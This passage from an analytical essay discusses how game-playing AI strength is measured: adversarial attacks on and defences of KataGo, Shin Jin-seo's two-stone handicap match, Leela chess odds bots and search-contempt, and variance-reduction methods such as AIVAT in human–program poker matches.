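KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one updated version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move.

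In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included more positions that players had found. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was causing the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

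| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
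| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The two-stone gift was a new kind of attack. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position makes the recapture illegal. The attacker can then rescue stones that had seemed lost.

The defences made attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with games from the project, reports that the ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but only 27% when it examined 65,536. The separately trained attacker almost never won against the nine-round defence when that program searched further. Even so, *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes KataGo's defences as incomplete.

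The nine-round result shows why patching one attack at a time is difficult. By the end, the defended program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to all the earlier attackers, but it still failed against new versions of the ring that differed in size, location, and the stones inside. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions with about the same effort, while the program apparently had to learn them almost separately.

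There is little newer evidence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, repeats that these attackers are weak players who trick KataGo into blunders, but it tests no new Go defences. KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, which are generally stronger for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that this change alone removes the weakness, and nobody seems to have published a test with newly trained attackers. As of late 2026, the best available evidence is that KataGo resists known attacks much better than it used to, but that a determined attacker could probably still find another.

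### Average strength and the worst case

A win by one of these methods proves that a weakness exists but gives almost no evidence about average strength. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of games against ordinary opponents and loses every game to anyone who knows the attack. If one opponent in a thousand knows it, KataGo's average win rate falls from 99% to 98.9%.

One reply is that strength should include the worst case, at least if other people will depend on the program. An average depends on who plays, and opponents don't enter at random when they have something to gain. A prize attracts people who know the attack, and publishing the attack teaches it to others. If half of KataGo's opponents learned it, the program's average in the example would fall below 50% without any change to the program.

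Judging a contestant only by its worst case goes too far, though. Every imperfect player loses to some opponent, and Wang and colleagues accept that players of a game as complex as Go will always have weak spots. They therefore also measured how much computing the attack needed. The ring attacker used about 14% as much as KataGo's own training, which rules out the explanation that they had used more computing to train a stronger Go player.

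The comparison with people is also uneven. Nobody can practise against a fixed copy of Lee Sedol until they find a sequence that beats him, so human champions may have similar weaknesses that no one has had the chance to discover. But a champion who lost a large ring of stones would watch for the attack in the next game. Tseng and colleagues point out that even novices can easily learn to defend against it. KataGo, by contrast, does not learn between games, so it can lose the same way until someone retrains it.

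Tseng and colleagues offer a practical way to report a program's worst case alongside its average score. They ask whether an opponent can make the program lose through blunders that a human would not commit, and how much computing it takes to train an attacker that wins reliably. KataGo's December 2023 network, examining 512 positions per move, could be made to lose this way, and an attacker trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo won 91% of the games.

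## Handicap matches

A top Go or chess program is nearly certain to win an even game against a human who doesn't know a method like the ring attack, so the result provides almost no information. Suppose a program is either 1,000 or 1,400 Elo points stronger than its opponent, and there are no draws. It would win 99.7% of even games with the smaller lead and 99.97% with the larger, so a win favours the larger lead by a likelihood ratio of only 1.003. A loss would favour the smaller lead by ten to one, but an observer would typically have to wait hundreds of games to see one.

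A handicap makes the result uncertain again. If the opponent receives one worth 1,200 points, the program wins 24% of its games if it has the smaller lead and 76% if it has the larger one. A single win by the program is then evidence for the larger lead, by a ratio of about 3.2 to 1.

A handicap match is meant to measure the break-even handicap, the head start at which each side scores 50%. Organisers can look for it by keeping the same two players and changing the head start. They can also fix the head start and find how strong a person must be to score 50%, which gives a break-even rating for that handicap.

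### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin's match with KataGo in July 2026 marked ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in even games. According to a Korean news report, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), Shin thought an even game was impossible to win, a three-stone head start would favour him, and two stones would give him a reasonable chance, so he chose two. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds.

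The players would complete all three games whatever the score. Shin earned 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, and two wins would also earn him a car worth about 100 million. Winning the last game would be worth about 150 million at 1–1, because it would also win him the car, but only 50 million at 2–0 or 0–2, when the car was already won or out of reach.

These prizes gave Shin a reason to try in every game, even a third game that could no longer change who won the match. They also did not distort his play. As in Lee's match with AlphaGo, he could not play for a draw, and a win by half a point paid as much as a win by twenty, so he could concentrate on winning each game.

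Shin lost the first game heavily. Another match report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the value of his two stones at about 17 points and describes his plan to keep that lead in the second game. He chose Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a long opening sequence that settles a large area early and leaves less of the board for a comeback. KataGo counterattacked in the middle game, and Shin briefly thought he was losing, but found the right reply and won by 4.5 points after almost five hours. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that he was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

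Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and take secure territory. KataGo changed its opening, but the game stayed quiet. Shin attacked at move 80, turned the attack into territory, and kept recounting the score until the end. He received 250 million won and the car.

Shin was the weaker player with a lead to protect, like Boris after winning his first game. Every fight gave KataGo a chance to outcalculate him, so he wanted as few as possible. 羊城晚报 adds a psychological reason to avoid fights. When a program starts one, or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent has to assume that it has already worked out the answer.

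Three games are too few to fix the break-even handicap precisely. Shin won two of them, which gives a 95% interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning a game on these terms. Many observers had expected him to win one game at most, partly because KataGo had dominated other professionals at two stones. With a 10% chance in each game, he would have won exactly two of three less than 3% of the time, compared with 37.5% of the time with an even chance. The result still favours an even chance over a 10% chance by 14 to 1, though it barely distinguishes an even chance from a 75% chance.

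The result is not evidence that Shin could win an even game. If the two stones were worth 17 or 18 points, KataGo gained about 13 points on him in the second game and about 7 in the third, so he would have lost both with the same play from an even start. This estimate is rough, because Shin gave up points for safety and KataGo took risks to catch up, but it matches his own opinion.

The handicap also limited KataGo to 20 seconds per move and stopped it from calculating while Shin was thinking, so with more time it might have been able to give a larger head start. The handicap a human needs also depends on how they play. Pelrine used the ring attack to win even after giving KataGo nine stones, while the reports of Shin's wins describe territorial play and careful endgames. Shin's two-stone handicap therefore measures the gap between KataGo and the best conventional human play.

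### Playing from behind

At the start of the third game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99%, although he had lost the first game with the same head start. Such an estimate assumes that both sides will play about as well as the program. That assumption suits an even game between programs, but it can lead a program to choose poor moves when it starts far behind a weaker opponent.

In Kaufman's chess example, a player in a lost position can either give up a rook or make a move that lets the opponent force checkmate with a sacrifice. Both moves lose against perfect play, but giving up the rook is close to resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might easily miss the checkmate. Kaufman defines the better move as the one with the higher expected result against the actual opponent.

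An engine that starts without a piece and searches deeply finds that every move loses, so it picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. Kaufman (2025) wrote in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Leela therefore had a best search depth for each handicap. Leela examined about 20,000 positions per move when it started without a knight, which took roughly a second, and only 800 when it started without its queen.

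One reader of that discussion objected that a match in which the human had far more time than Leela was played at time odds as well as knight odds. Kaufman replied that more time would have made Leela play worse.

### Training against human-like opponents

Leela's first odds bots used an ordinary network with contempt. The developers then began to train networks especially for these games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and Kolby Mcgowan, another member of the project, describe the method:

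1. The developers start with a strong Leela network, since training a new one from nothing would take millions of games.
2. They make Leela play without a piece against a network that imitates human players. The two never swap colours.
3. They train the network further on between 100,000 and 500,000 of these games.

Because the colours stay fixed, the network learns to play strongly for one side and to predict human moves for the other. Leela's search can then look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. But a network trained as White can't simply play as Black. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* describes a modified version of the engine that swaps the colours before it evaluates a position. The post also reports that ordinary networks had particular trouble without bishops, and sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there.

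The new networks made the bots much stronger. Navara scored 75% in six games against the first knight-odds bot, with three minutes plus two seconds per move. Liang, who had almost the same rating, scored 20% at that speed against a bot with a specialised network. The gap between the two scores is equivalent to about 430 Elo points, although it is based on only 16 games.

### Search-contempt step by step

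Even a network that predicts human moves can't stop a deep search from finding the best replies. Leela normally searches by following one line of play at a time and adding a new position at the end. At each position along the way, it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network initially gave the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search try moves it has rarely visited. As visits accumulate, Q matters more, and the search concentrates on the strongest moves for both sides.

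Search-contempt, which Joshi introduced, changes this procedure only when it is the opponent's turn:

1. The search uses the normal rule until it has visited the position a set number of times.
2. It then records the share of visits that each reply has received.
3. After that, it picks replies at random in those proportions, even if it discovers that one of them is terrible.

The search continues to improve Leela's own moves as usual. Suppose the limit is ten visits, and the search has by then tried a natural reply six times and the correct one four times. Leela would win 90% of games after the natural reply and 10% after the correct one. Search-contempt values the trap at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, however long it continues. The ordinary search shifts its visits to the correct reply, so its value for the trap falls towards 0.10. If a quiet alternative is worth 0.30, the ordinary search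 ends up choosing it, while search-contempt chooses the trap.

This explains why, in Joshi's queen-odds test, the ordinary search got worse between 800 and 20,000 positions per move while search-contempt kept improving. Even with 100 positions per move, search-contempt won 37% of games and the ordinary search won 23%.

Freezing the replies too early also causes mistakes, because Leela may overlook an obvious defence. Mcgowan says that a later version therefore divides the search between the two methods and relies more on the frozen replies as the search continues. In very long searches, Leela still finds the flaws in its own traps. One possible remedy is to model the opponent's decisions separately from Leela's own, as the attacker did against KataGo.

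### What an odds score measures

A handicap score measures both the stronger side's general strength and its skill at exploiting mistakes, and the two can move in opposite directions. More search makes an ordinary engine stronger in even games, but in Joshi's test it lowered the engine's score at queen odds. Someone who saw only the odds results would have concluded that the engine had become weaker.

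Some of the odds bots' skill still works against any opponent. In the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one player suggested that Leela's tricky moves work well against people but probably not against engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a side that is behind should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, because eight units of material against nine is better than four against five. He also reported that the odds bots did much better than normal engines against programs that imitate humans, and he expected a smaller advantage against traditional engines. Nobody seems to have published a comparison that separates the general skill from the skill at exploiting people.

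### Results against grandmasters

The table shows the main matches. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) gives the results for Komodo and its successor, Komodo Dragon. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) gives the score of an unofficial match with Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman reported most of the later results, including one in another forum thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025).

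| Year | Grandmaster | Engine | Missing piece | Time for the human | Human–engine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 5–1 |
| 2021 | Anthony Wirig | Komodo Dragon | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 6–3 |
| 2022 | Eugene Perelshteyn | Komodo Dragon | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 4–2 |
| 2022 | Ben Finegold | Komodo Dragon | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 4–2 |
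| 2024 | David Navara | Leela with contempt | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 7–3 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Leela, odds network | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 3–15 |
| 2024 | Unnamed Israeli | Leela | Knight | 20 min + 5 s | 4½–5½ |
| 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Leela, odds network | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4½–3½ |
| 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Leela, odds network | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | ½–8½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela, odds network | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–14 |
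| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Leela, odds network | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4½–9½ |
| 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | Leela, odds network | Queen | 3 min | 1–3 |

At the same time limit and handicap, Komodo Dragon scored 33% against three grandmasters, and Leela scored 83% against Lenderman. If the opponents were equally strong, Leela performed about 400 Elo points better than Komodo Dragon.

Benjamin's match is the best evidence about slow games against a grandmaster. He was rated 2473 and had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue in 1997. He won the first two games, and Leela won one of the other six. After the first day, the developers raised Leela's search from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, because a player with so much time would see more than the opponent they had assumed. Leela scored 3–2 in the remaining five games. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement could be a coincidence,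 and five games are far too few to tell.

The total score puts Leela, playing without a knight, at a rating of roughly 2430, about 44 rating points below Benjamin. Luck alone would typically shift that estimate by about 75 points. The result also comes from a weaker bot than the current one, because the developers added search-contempt a month later.

### Break-even ratings and the clock

The latest published figures are from December 2025 and March 2026, except for the queen-odds figure, which is from January 2025. Some are performance ratings and others are the developers' estimates. A performance rating is also a break-even rating here, because an opponent with that rating should score 50%.

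| Missing material | Time for the human | Break-even rating | Rating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s | About 2000 | FIDE |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | About 2400 | FIDE |
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s | About 2600 | FIDE |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | About 2900 | FIDE |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 min + 1 s | About 2600 | FIDE |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 min + 1 s | 2860 | Lichess blitz |
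| Queen | 1 min | 3350 | Lichess bullet |

The performance rating depends heavily on the rating list used. The same queen-for-knight games give 2582 on FIDE's blitz list, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. A headline that an engine without its queen can beat a 3000-rated player may therefore refer to someone with a much lower official rating.

The figure for knight odds in slow games is the least certain. In its account of the Jerusalem event, the Leela Chess Zero project cites a win against the top-rated international master there as confirmation of the 2600 estimate, but a single game can't confirm much. Benjamin's match offers better support, since adding the 150 points that search-contempt gained online to 2430 gives 2580. This assumes that the gain was as large in slow games, which nobody has tested properly.

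If the estimate is right, a player rated 2750 should still score about 70% against Leela in a slow knight-odds match. Blass (2025), who organised the Jerusalem event, likewise wrote in October that Leela would lose to top humans under those conditions.

People gain much more than Leela from extra time. In the queen-for-knight games, the bot's performance rating fell by more than 100 points when players received an extra second per move. Players needed over 70 moves on average to beat Leela, and many failed to win endgames while still a piece ahead. The Leela Chess Zero project had earlier estimated the bot's performance rating at queen odds as 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit.

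The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the gap between blitz and classical games at rook odds is about 600 rating points, compared with the usual estimate of 500 for chess in general. It subtracts Leela's performance in the classical games in Jerusalem (2321) from its blitz performance against players in the world top 50 (2909). But the blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714 and the Jerusalem players only 2166, and many in Jerusalem were probably underrated. Against the titled players there, Leela performed at 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490. These results therefore provide little evidence that extra time matters more in handicap games than in chess generally.

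The human player's goal also affects the score. Kaufman suggested that Nakamura would have about an even chance at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds per move. Another forum member replied that Nakamura's 2–14 score implied a gap of 338 rating points, which seemed too much for extra time to close. Kaufman estimated that tripling the time was worth about 200 rating points, and argued that the score exaggerated the gap because Nakamura wanted a second win and sometimes resigned instead of defending for a draw. Kaufman thought Nakamura might have scored three points instead of two if he had been trying to maximise his score, which would lower the implied gap by more than 80 rating points, to about 255.

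### Do handicaps convert to Elo?

If every handicap had a fixed value in Elo points, a handicap match could reveal the players' rating gap in even games. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* gives such a conversion for Leela Chess Zero's bots. It counts a knight as 3 points of material, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9, with each point worth roughly 70 Elo. Having White is worth about another 100 Elo.

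By this rule, the difference between giving a knight and giving a rook should be about 112 Elo points. The table compares that prediction with later results.

| Evidence | Elo difference between knight and rook odds |
|---|---|
| Conversion rule | 112 |
| Nakamura's two blitz matches, adjusted for colour | About 150 |
| Break-even estimates for classical games | 200 |
| Blitz games against players in the world top 50 | About 360 |

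Nakamura's results are compatible with the rule, since luck could easily shift the difference by 135 points. The games against the top 50 don't fit it, because those players scored 4% at knight odds and 25% at rook odds, and luck would typically change the difference between the two by only about 80 points. The groups weren't identical, but Leela was improving during this period, which would have made the later rook-odds games harder for the humans.

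The rule is even less accurate as a measure of the gap in games without a handicap. It values a knight at 210 Elo points, so if a player rated 2600 breaks even with Leela at knight odds, Leela should be rated about 2810 with all its pieces. The best human players would then have a good chance against it. But Kaufman expects even the knight-odds network to win every normal game against any human, except for perhaps one draw in many thousands.

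A piece has no fixed Elo value because its effect depends on who is playing. Two beginners lose pieces so often that an extra knight changes little. Between two perfect players, an extra rook would almost certainly decide every game, which no finite rating difference does. Stronger players and longer time limits move a contest towards the second case. This may be why the estimated effect of giving a second knight in classical games is 600 Elo points, when the rule predicts 210.

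The engine's training also matters. A queen is worth about as much as two rooks by either set of piece values the Leela Chess Zero project has published, but Leela does much better without a queen than without two rooks. The project's developers think a network trained for two-rook odds might change this.

The Elo curve fits these games poorly. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance rating was 2860 on the Lichess scale, so players rated above that should have scored more than half, but only Xiong did. If stronger players gain less than the formula predicts, the break-even rating will depend on who played.

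Break-even ratings are still useful for tracking one engine at one handicap and time limit. Shin's result in Go is similarly a rough measure of the head start he needed under the match conditions. Neither measures how often the human would win without a head start.

### Handicaps that follow the score

Organisers often don't know the right handicap in advance, so some matches adjust it as they go. In the ten-game *jūbango*, a four-win lead changed the handicap. If the players had been alternating colours, the weaker player would now take Black in two games out of three, then in every game, and eventually receive extra stones. Black moves first, and these matches gave White no points in compensation, so having Black was an advantage.

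Go Seigen's match with Kitani Minoru, which began in 1939, shows how changing the handicap during a match affects the score. Go led 5–1 after six games, and Kitani then received Black in two games out of three. Kitani won three of the last four, so Go won the match only 6–4. The first six games are much stronger evidence of Go's superiority than the total is, and the last four suggest that the new terms matched the players more evenly. Someone who saw only the total would think they had played all ten games on equal terms and finished close together.

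A change of handicap is weak evidence by itself that one player is stronger. Two equal players who play eight games without draws have a 36% chance that one of them will get four wins ahead at some point and force the other to accept a handicap, which is 18% for each player. A player who wins 70% of games gets that far ahead 59% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.3. The traditional rule works best if the players continue long enough to reverse a mistaken handicap.

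The match between Leela and Navara used a similar idea with time instead of stones. Naphthalin wrote beforehand that one aim was to find out how much time a strong grandmaster needed for an even chance. The match would begin with five minutes plus three seconds per move, and the organisers could change the limit depending on the score. Navara played six of the ten games at a faster limit of three minutes plus two seconds and scored 4½ points in them. He therefore probably needed even less time for an even chance against that version of Leela, but the match did not establish how much.

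### Hiding strength before the handicap

A contestant who wants to win a handicap match benefits from looking weak when the organisers choose the terms. Suppose Shin would win half his games with two stones and three-quarters with three, and the prizes are the same. In addition to his fee, he would expect to earn 125 million won at two stones:

- 75 million from an average of 1.5 wins
- 50 million from a 50% chance of getting the car.

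With three stones, the same calculation gives about 197 million won. At these invented odds, an extra stone is worth 72 million won, so a player who cared only about money might have lost some practice games to get it.

Korean professionals train with KataGo, so Shin was well placed to judge how many stones he needed, and the organisers had to rely partly on his opinion. He publicly turned down the easier terms, so he was probably not hiding his strength, but organisers can't always rely on a contestant's pride.

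Losing on purpose is less attractive if the losses count in the match. Imagine a ten-game match between equal players in which the handicap changes when one side gets four wins ahead. A player who loses the first four games on purpose might then win 80% of the remaining six, for an average of 4.8 wins, slightly fewer than the five he could expect by trying throughout. If he could lose four practice games instead and begin the match with the larger handicap, he would average eight wins out of ten.

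A handicap set from a contestant's best results is harder to manipulate than one set from an average, because a good result is much harder to fake than a bad one. Golf's World Handicap System uses the best eight of a player's last 20 rounds, so a few deliberately bad rounds may have no effect. The method still fails if the contestant has held back in nearly every game the organisers can see.

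## Scoring by margin and removing luck

In May 2017, AlphaGo won the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Ke resigned the other two. The half-point margin doesn't show that the players were almost equal, because a bigger win would have been worth no more to AlphaGo. In VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis explains that the program always tried to maximise its chance of winning, not the size of the win.

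Suppose a program is ahead late in the game and has two good moves. One wins 99% of the time, by about one point, and the other wins 97% of the time, by about twelve. AlphaGo would choose the first. After several choices like this, a comfortable lead can shrink to half a point while the chance of winning rises. A half-point win may then be nearly as likely against a much weaker opponent as against a slightly weaker one, so the margin is almost useless for telling the two apart. This version of AlphaGo had already won 60 consecutive online games against professionals, which is a better guide to its relative strength.

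The margin can also mislead when the program is behind. In *Wishful Thinking*, Go programmer Kierulf (2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed in the game it lost to Lee Sedol. Once its chance of winning dropped, it made threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost it points. The size of a loss did not affect AlphaGo's choice of moves, so it did not try to save those points.

KataGo's training gives points some value of their own. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the aim was to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. KataGo maximises the average of

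u_win + c · f((x − x₀)/b)

Here u_win is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final lead in points, b is the width of the board, and f is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The constant c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days of training. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score it predicts, so an extra point still has value when KataGo is far ahead. The curve flattens at both ends, which limits the incentive to gamble on a huge gain.

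With c at 0.4, a certain win is worth at least 0.6 and a certain loss at most −0.6, so points never outweigh the result. When two moves have similar chances of winning, however, KataGo prefers the one that gains more points. Its margins are therefore more informative than AlphaGo's, but they also depend on the opponent's goals. Shin earned the same for any win, and he gave up points for safety.

### Win rates in poker

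Poker is scored by margin, so each player tries to win as many chips as possible over many hands. Most poker contests between humans and programs used two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares up to five public ones, and bets over four rounds. In limit hold'em, bets have a fixed size, while in no-limit a player can bet everything at once.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand). The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizeable advantage, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

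The result of a single hand is mostly luck. If σ is the standard deviation of the result per hand, the standard error of the average over n hands is

σ / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a σ of about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds, in a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself. Over 10,000 hands, the standard error would be 130 mbb, more than twice the advantage a professional hopes for.

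### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

One way to reduce luck is to play each deal twice with the cards reversed. Two human teammates play separate copies of the program in different rooms, and each human gets the cards that the program gets against the other. In an example from *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), one human has a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000. The other human has the kings and loses $10,000, so the team loses $5,000 overall even though it held the same cards as the program.

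Duplicate deals can't remove all the luck, because players also choose some of their actions at random. A good player has to bluff unpredictably, and a bluff may happen to come when the opponent has a strong hand.

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects for both kinds of luck. It needs a rough estimate of how much each position is worth, and it needs to know how likely the program was to choose each action. The correction works as follows:

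1. Before each new card, average the estimated values of the positions that could follow.
2. Subtract the estimated value of the position that did follow.
3. Do the same for each of the program's decisions.
4. Add all these differences to the program's actual winnings.

Suppose the next card has a one-in-four chance of leaving the program with a position worth 9 big blinds, and otherwise leaves it with one worth −1. The average value is 1.5. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 7.5 from the program's result, and if it doesn't, AIVAT adds 2.5. Over many hands these corrections average zero: 0.25 × (−7.5) + 0.75 × 2.5 = 0. They would still average zero if the estimates of 9 and −1 were wrong, because AIVAT uses the same estimates to calculate both the average and the corrections. Bad estimates remove less luck, but they don't favour either side.

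AIVAT also averages the result over every hand the program might have had, weighting each hand by how likely the program was to have played it the same way. It can do this because the opponent can't see the program's cards, so a human who raised would have raised no matter what the program held.

The next table shows how many hands each method would need to detect a true advantage of 50 mbb per hand. Each count is the number of hands that reduces the standard error to 25 mbb, which puts the expected result two standard errors above zero. With that many hands, a contestant with this advantage would still pass a test at the 95% level only about half the time.

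| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 270,000 |
| Duplicate deals | 10.9 | 189,000 |
| Correcting only for the cards | 10.6 | 181,000 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 26,000 |

The figures for duplicate deals assume a correlation of −0.3 between the two results from each deal, an invented value. The other figures come from Burch and colleagues' measurements. AIVAT works even better with more accurate estimates. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) used the program's own estimates and reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of about 44.

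### What the humans were paid for

The table gives the main matches, with results from the program's point of view.

| Program and year | Game | Hands | Result, in mbb per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | Two-player limit | 3,990 | −10 |
| Polaris, 2008 | Two-player limit | 6,000 | +33 |
| Claudico, 2015 | Two-player no-limit | 80,000 | −92 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | Two-player no-limit | 44,852 | +486 (AIVAT) |
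| Libratus, 2017 | Two-player no-limit | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus against five humans, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 | +48 (AIVAT) |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one human, 2019 | Six-player no-limit | 10,000 | +32 (AIVAT) |

These averages are the best evidence of strength if the humans were trying to win as many chips as possible. Paying players in proportion to the chips they won would encourage that, but none of these matches used quite such a simple rule.

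Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, played professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in four duplicate sessions of 500 hands. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* sets out the rules. A session counted as a tie if neither side led by more than 25 small bets (the smaller of the two fixed bet sizes). The humans received $5,000 for a win, $2,500 for a tie and nothing for a loss. Card Player, a poker magazine, reported that the two players would split $50,000 if they won all four sessions.

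This pay rewarded reaching a threshold. A team 30 small bets ahead near the end of a session had reason to avoid large pots, and one 30 behind had reason to take risks. But the two humans could not communicate during play, so neither knew the team's score. In the second session Laak won $1,570 and could easily have thought his team was winning, but Eslami lost $2,495 with the opposite cards, and Polaris won the session.

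The humans won two sessions, tied one and lost one. They finished $395 ahead, or about 40 small bets. The University of Alberta listed the overall result as a human win, but reported no statistically significant difference in skill and suggested that Polaris might have made slightly better decisions. Over the whole match, the humans' lead per deal was less than half the lead per deal needed to win a session.

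An improved Polaris won the rematch in 2008. WordDisk's *Polaris (poker bot)* gives the result as three wins, two losses and a tie, with a total gain of 195 big blinds. University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* (2008) reports that Polaris finished the tied session five small bets ahead. Ho's *U of A computer wins poker competition* quotes Michael Bowling, who led the team, as saying there was "no question" that Polaris was playing at the level of the best humans. He was claiming less than superiority, but six sessions with such a close result can't settle even that claim.

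### Relative pay for Claudico's opponents

Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico played four leading specialists in no-limit hold'em: Bjorn Li, Doug Polk, Dong Kim and Jason Les. Each played 20,000 hands, in duplicate pairs. According to Ganzfried, who helped build the program, each player received $10,000 of the $100,000 prize money, and the top three split the other $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. The Robot Report lists the players' chip totals, which imply the following payments.

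| Player | Chips won | Pay under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Li | +529,033 | $44,676 |
| Polk | +213,671 | $26,735 |
| Kim | +70,491 | $18,589 |
| Les | −80,482 | $10,000 |

The formula rewarded players for beating one another. If each of the four players had won 300,000 fewer chips, Claudico would have won the match and every payment would have been the same. A player who discovered a weakness in the program had a financial reason to keep it from the others.

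The formula still rewarded average winnings fairly well for the players near the top. Winning another 100,000 chips would have earned Li about $2,200 more, while losing 100,000 would have cost him about $2,700, so he had a slight reason to be cautious. Les, in last place, would have earned $10,000 whether he won or lost 100,000 chips. His pay would have risen only if he gained more than 150,000 chips on Kim, which gave him a reason to play boldly.

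The pay also depended on luck that the match score had removed. Polk and Les played the same deals with the cards reversed, but the pay formula used each player's own chip total, so Polk may have earned more than Les partly because he had better cards.

### The dispute over a "statistical tie"

The humans won 732,713 chips in total, or 7,327 big blinds. Carnegie Mellon called this a statistical tie because the lead was too small to be statistically significant (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Card Player's *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* reported a human victory and put "statistical tie" in quotation marks.

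The university had a reasonable point, because poker involves a lot of luck and 80,000 hands were not enough to rule out luck as the explanation at the usual 95% level. Calling the match a clear defeat could have exaggerated the evidence. Burch and colleagues, from a rival group, also thought a result on the edge of significance was hard to draw a conclusion from.

But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the players were equal. Ganzfried himself called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans" and reported that it was significant at the 90% level. If he used a two-sided test, the standard error was between about 47 and 56 mbb per hand. The 95% interval for the humans' advantage would then run from roughly zero to at least 180 mbb per hand, more than three times the margin a professional considers sizeable.

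Likelihood ratios make the disagreement easier to settle. With those standard errors, a 50 mbb advantage for the humans would make the result only three to five times as probable as equality would, so the match was weak evidence against equality. The same human advantage would make the result between 19 and 67 times as probable as a 50 mbb advantage for Claudico would, so the match was strong evidence that Claudico was not better by that much.

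"Inconclusive" would have been a better description than "tie". Showing that two players are within 50 mbb of each other requires the whole interval to fit inside that range, which would have taken roughly four times as many hands even if the final score had been exactly level. Under Polaris's 25-bet rule, small differences also counted as ties, but everyone knew the limit beforehand, and it decided only what the humans were paid.

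### Prizes for the best three against DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online and asked each to complete 3,000 hands in four weeks. They offered the top three finishers prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. A player could win a prize without beating DeepStack.

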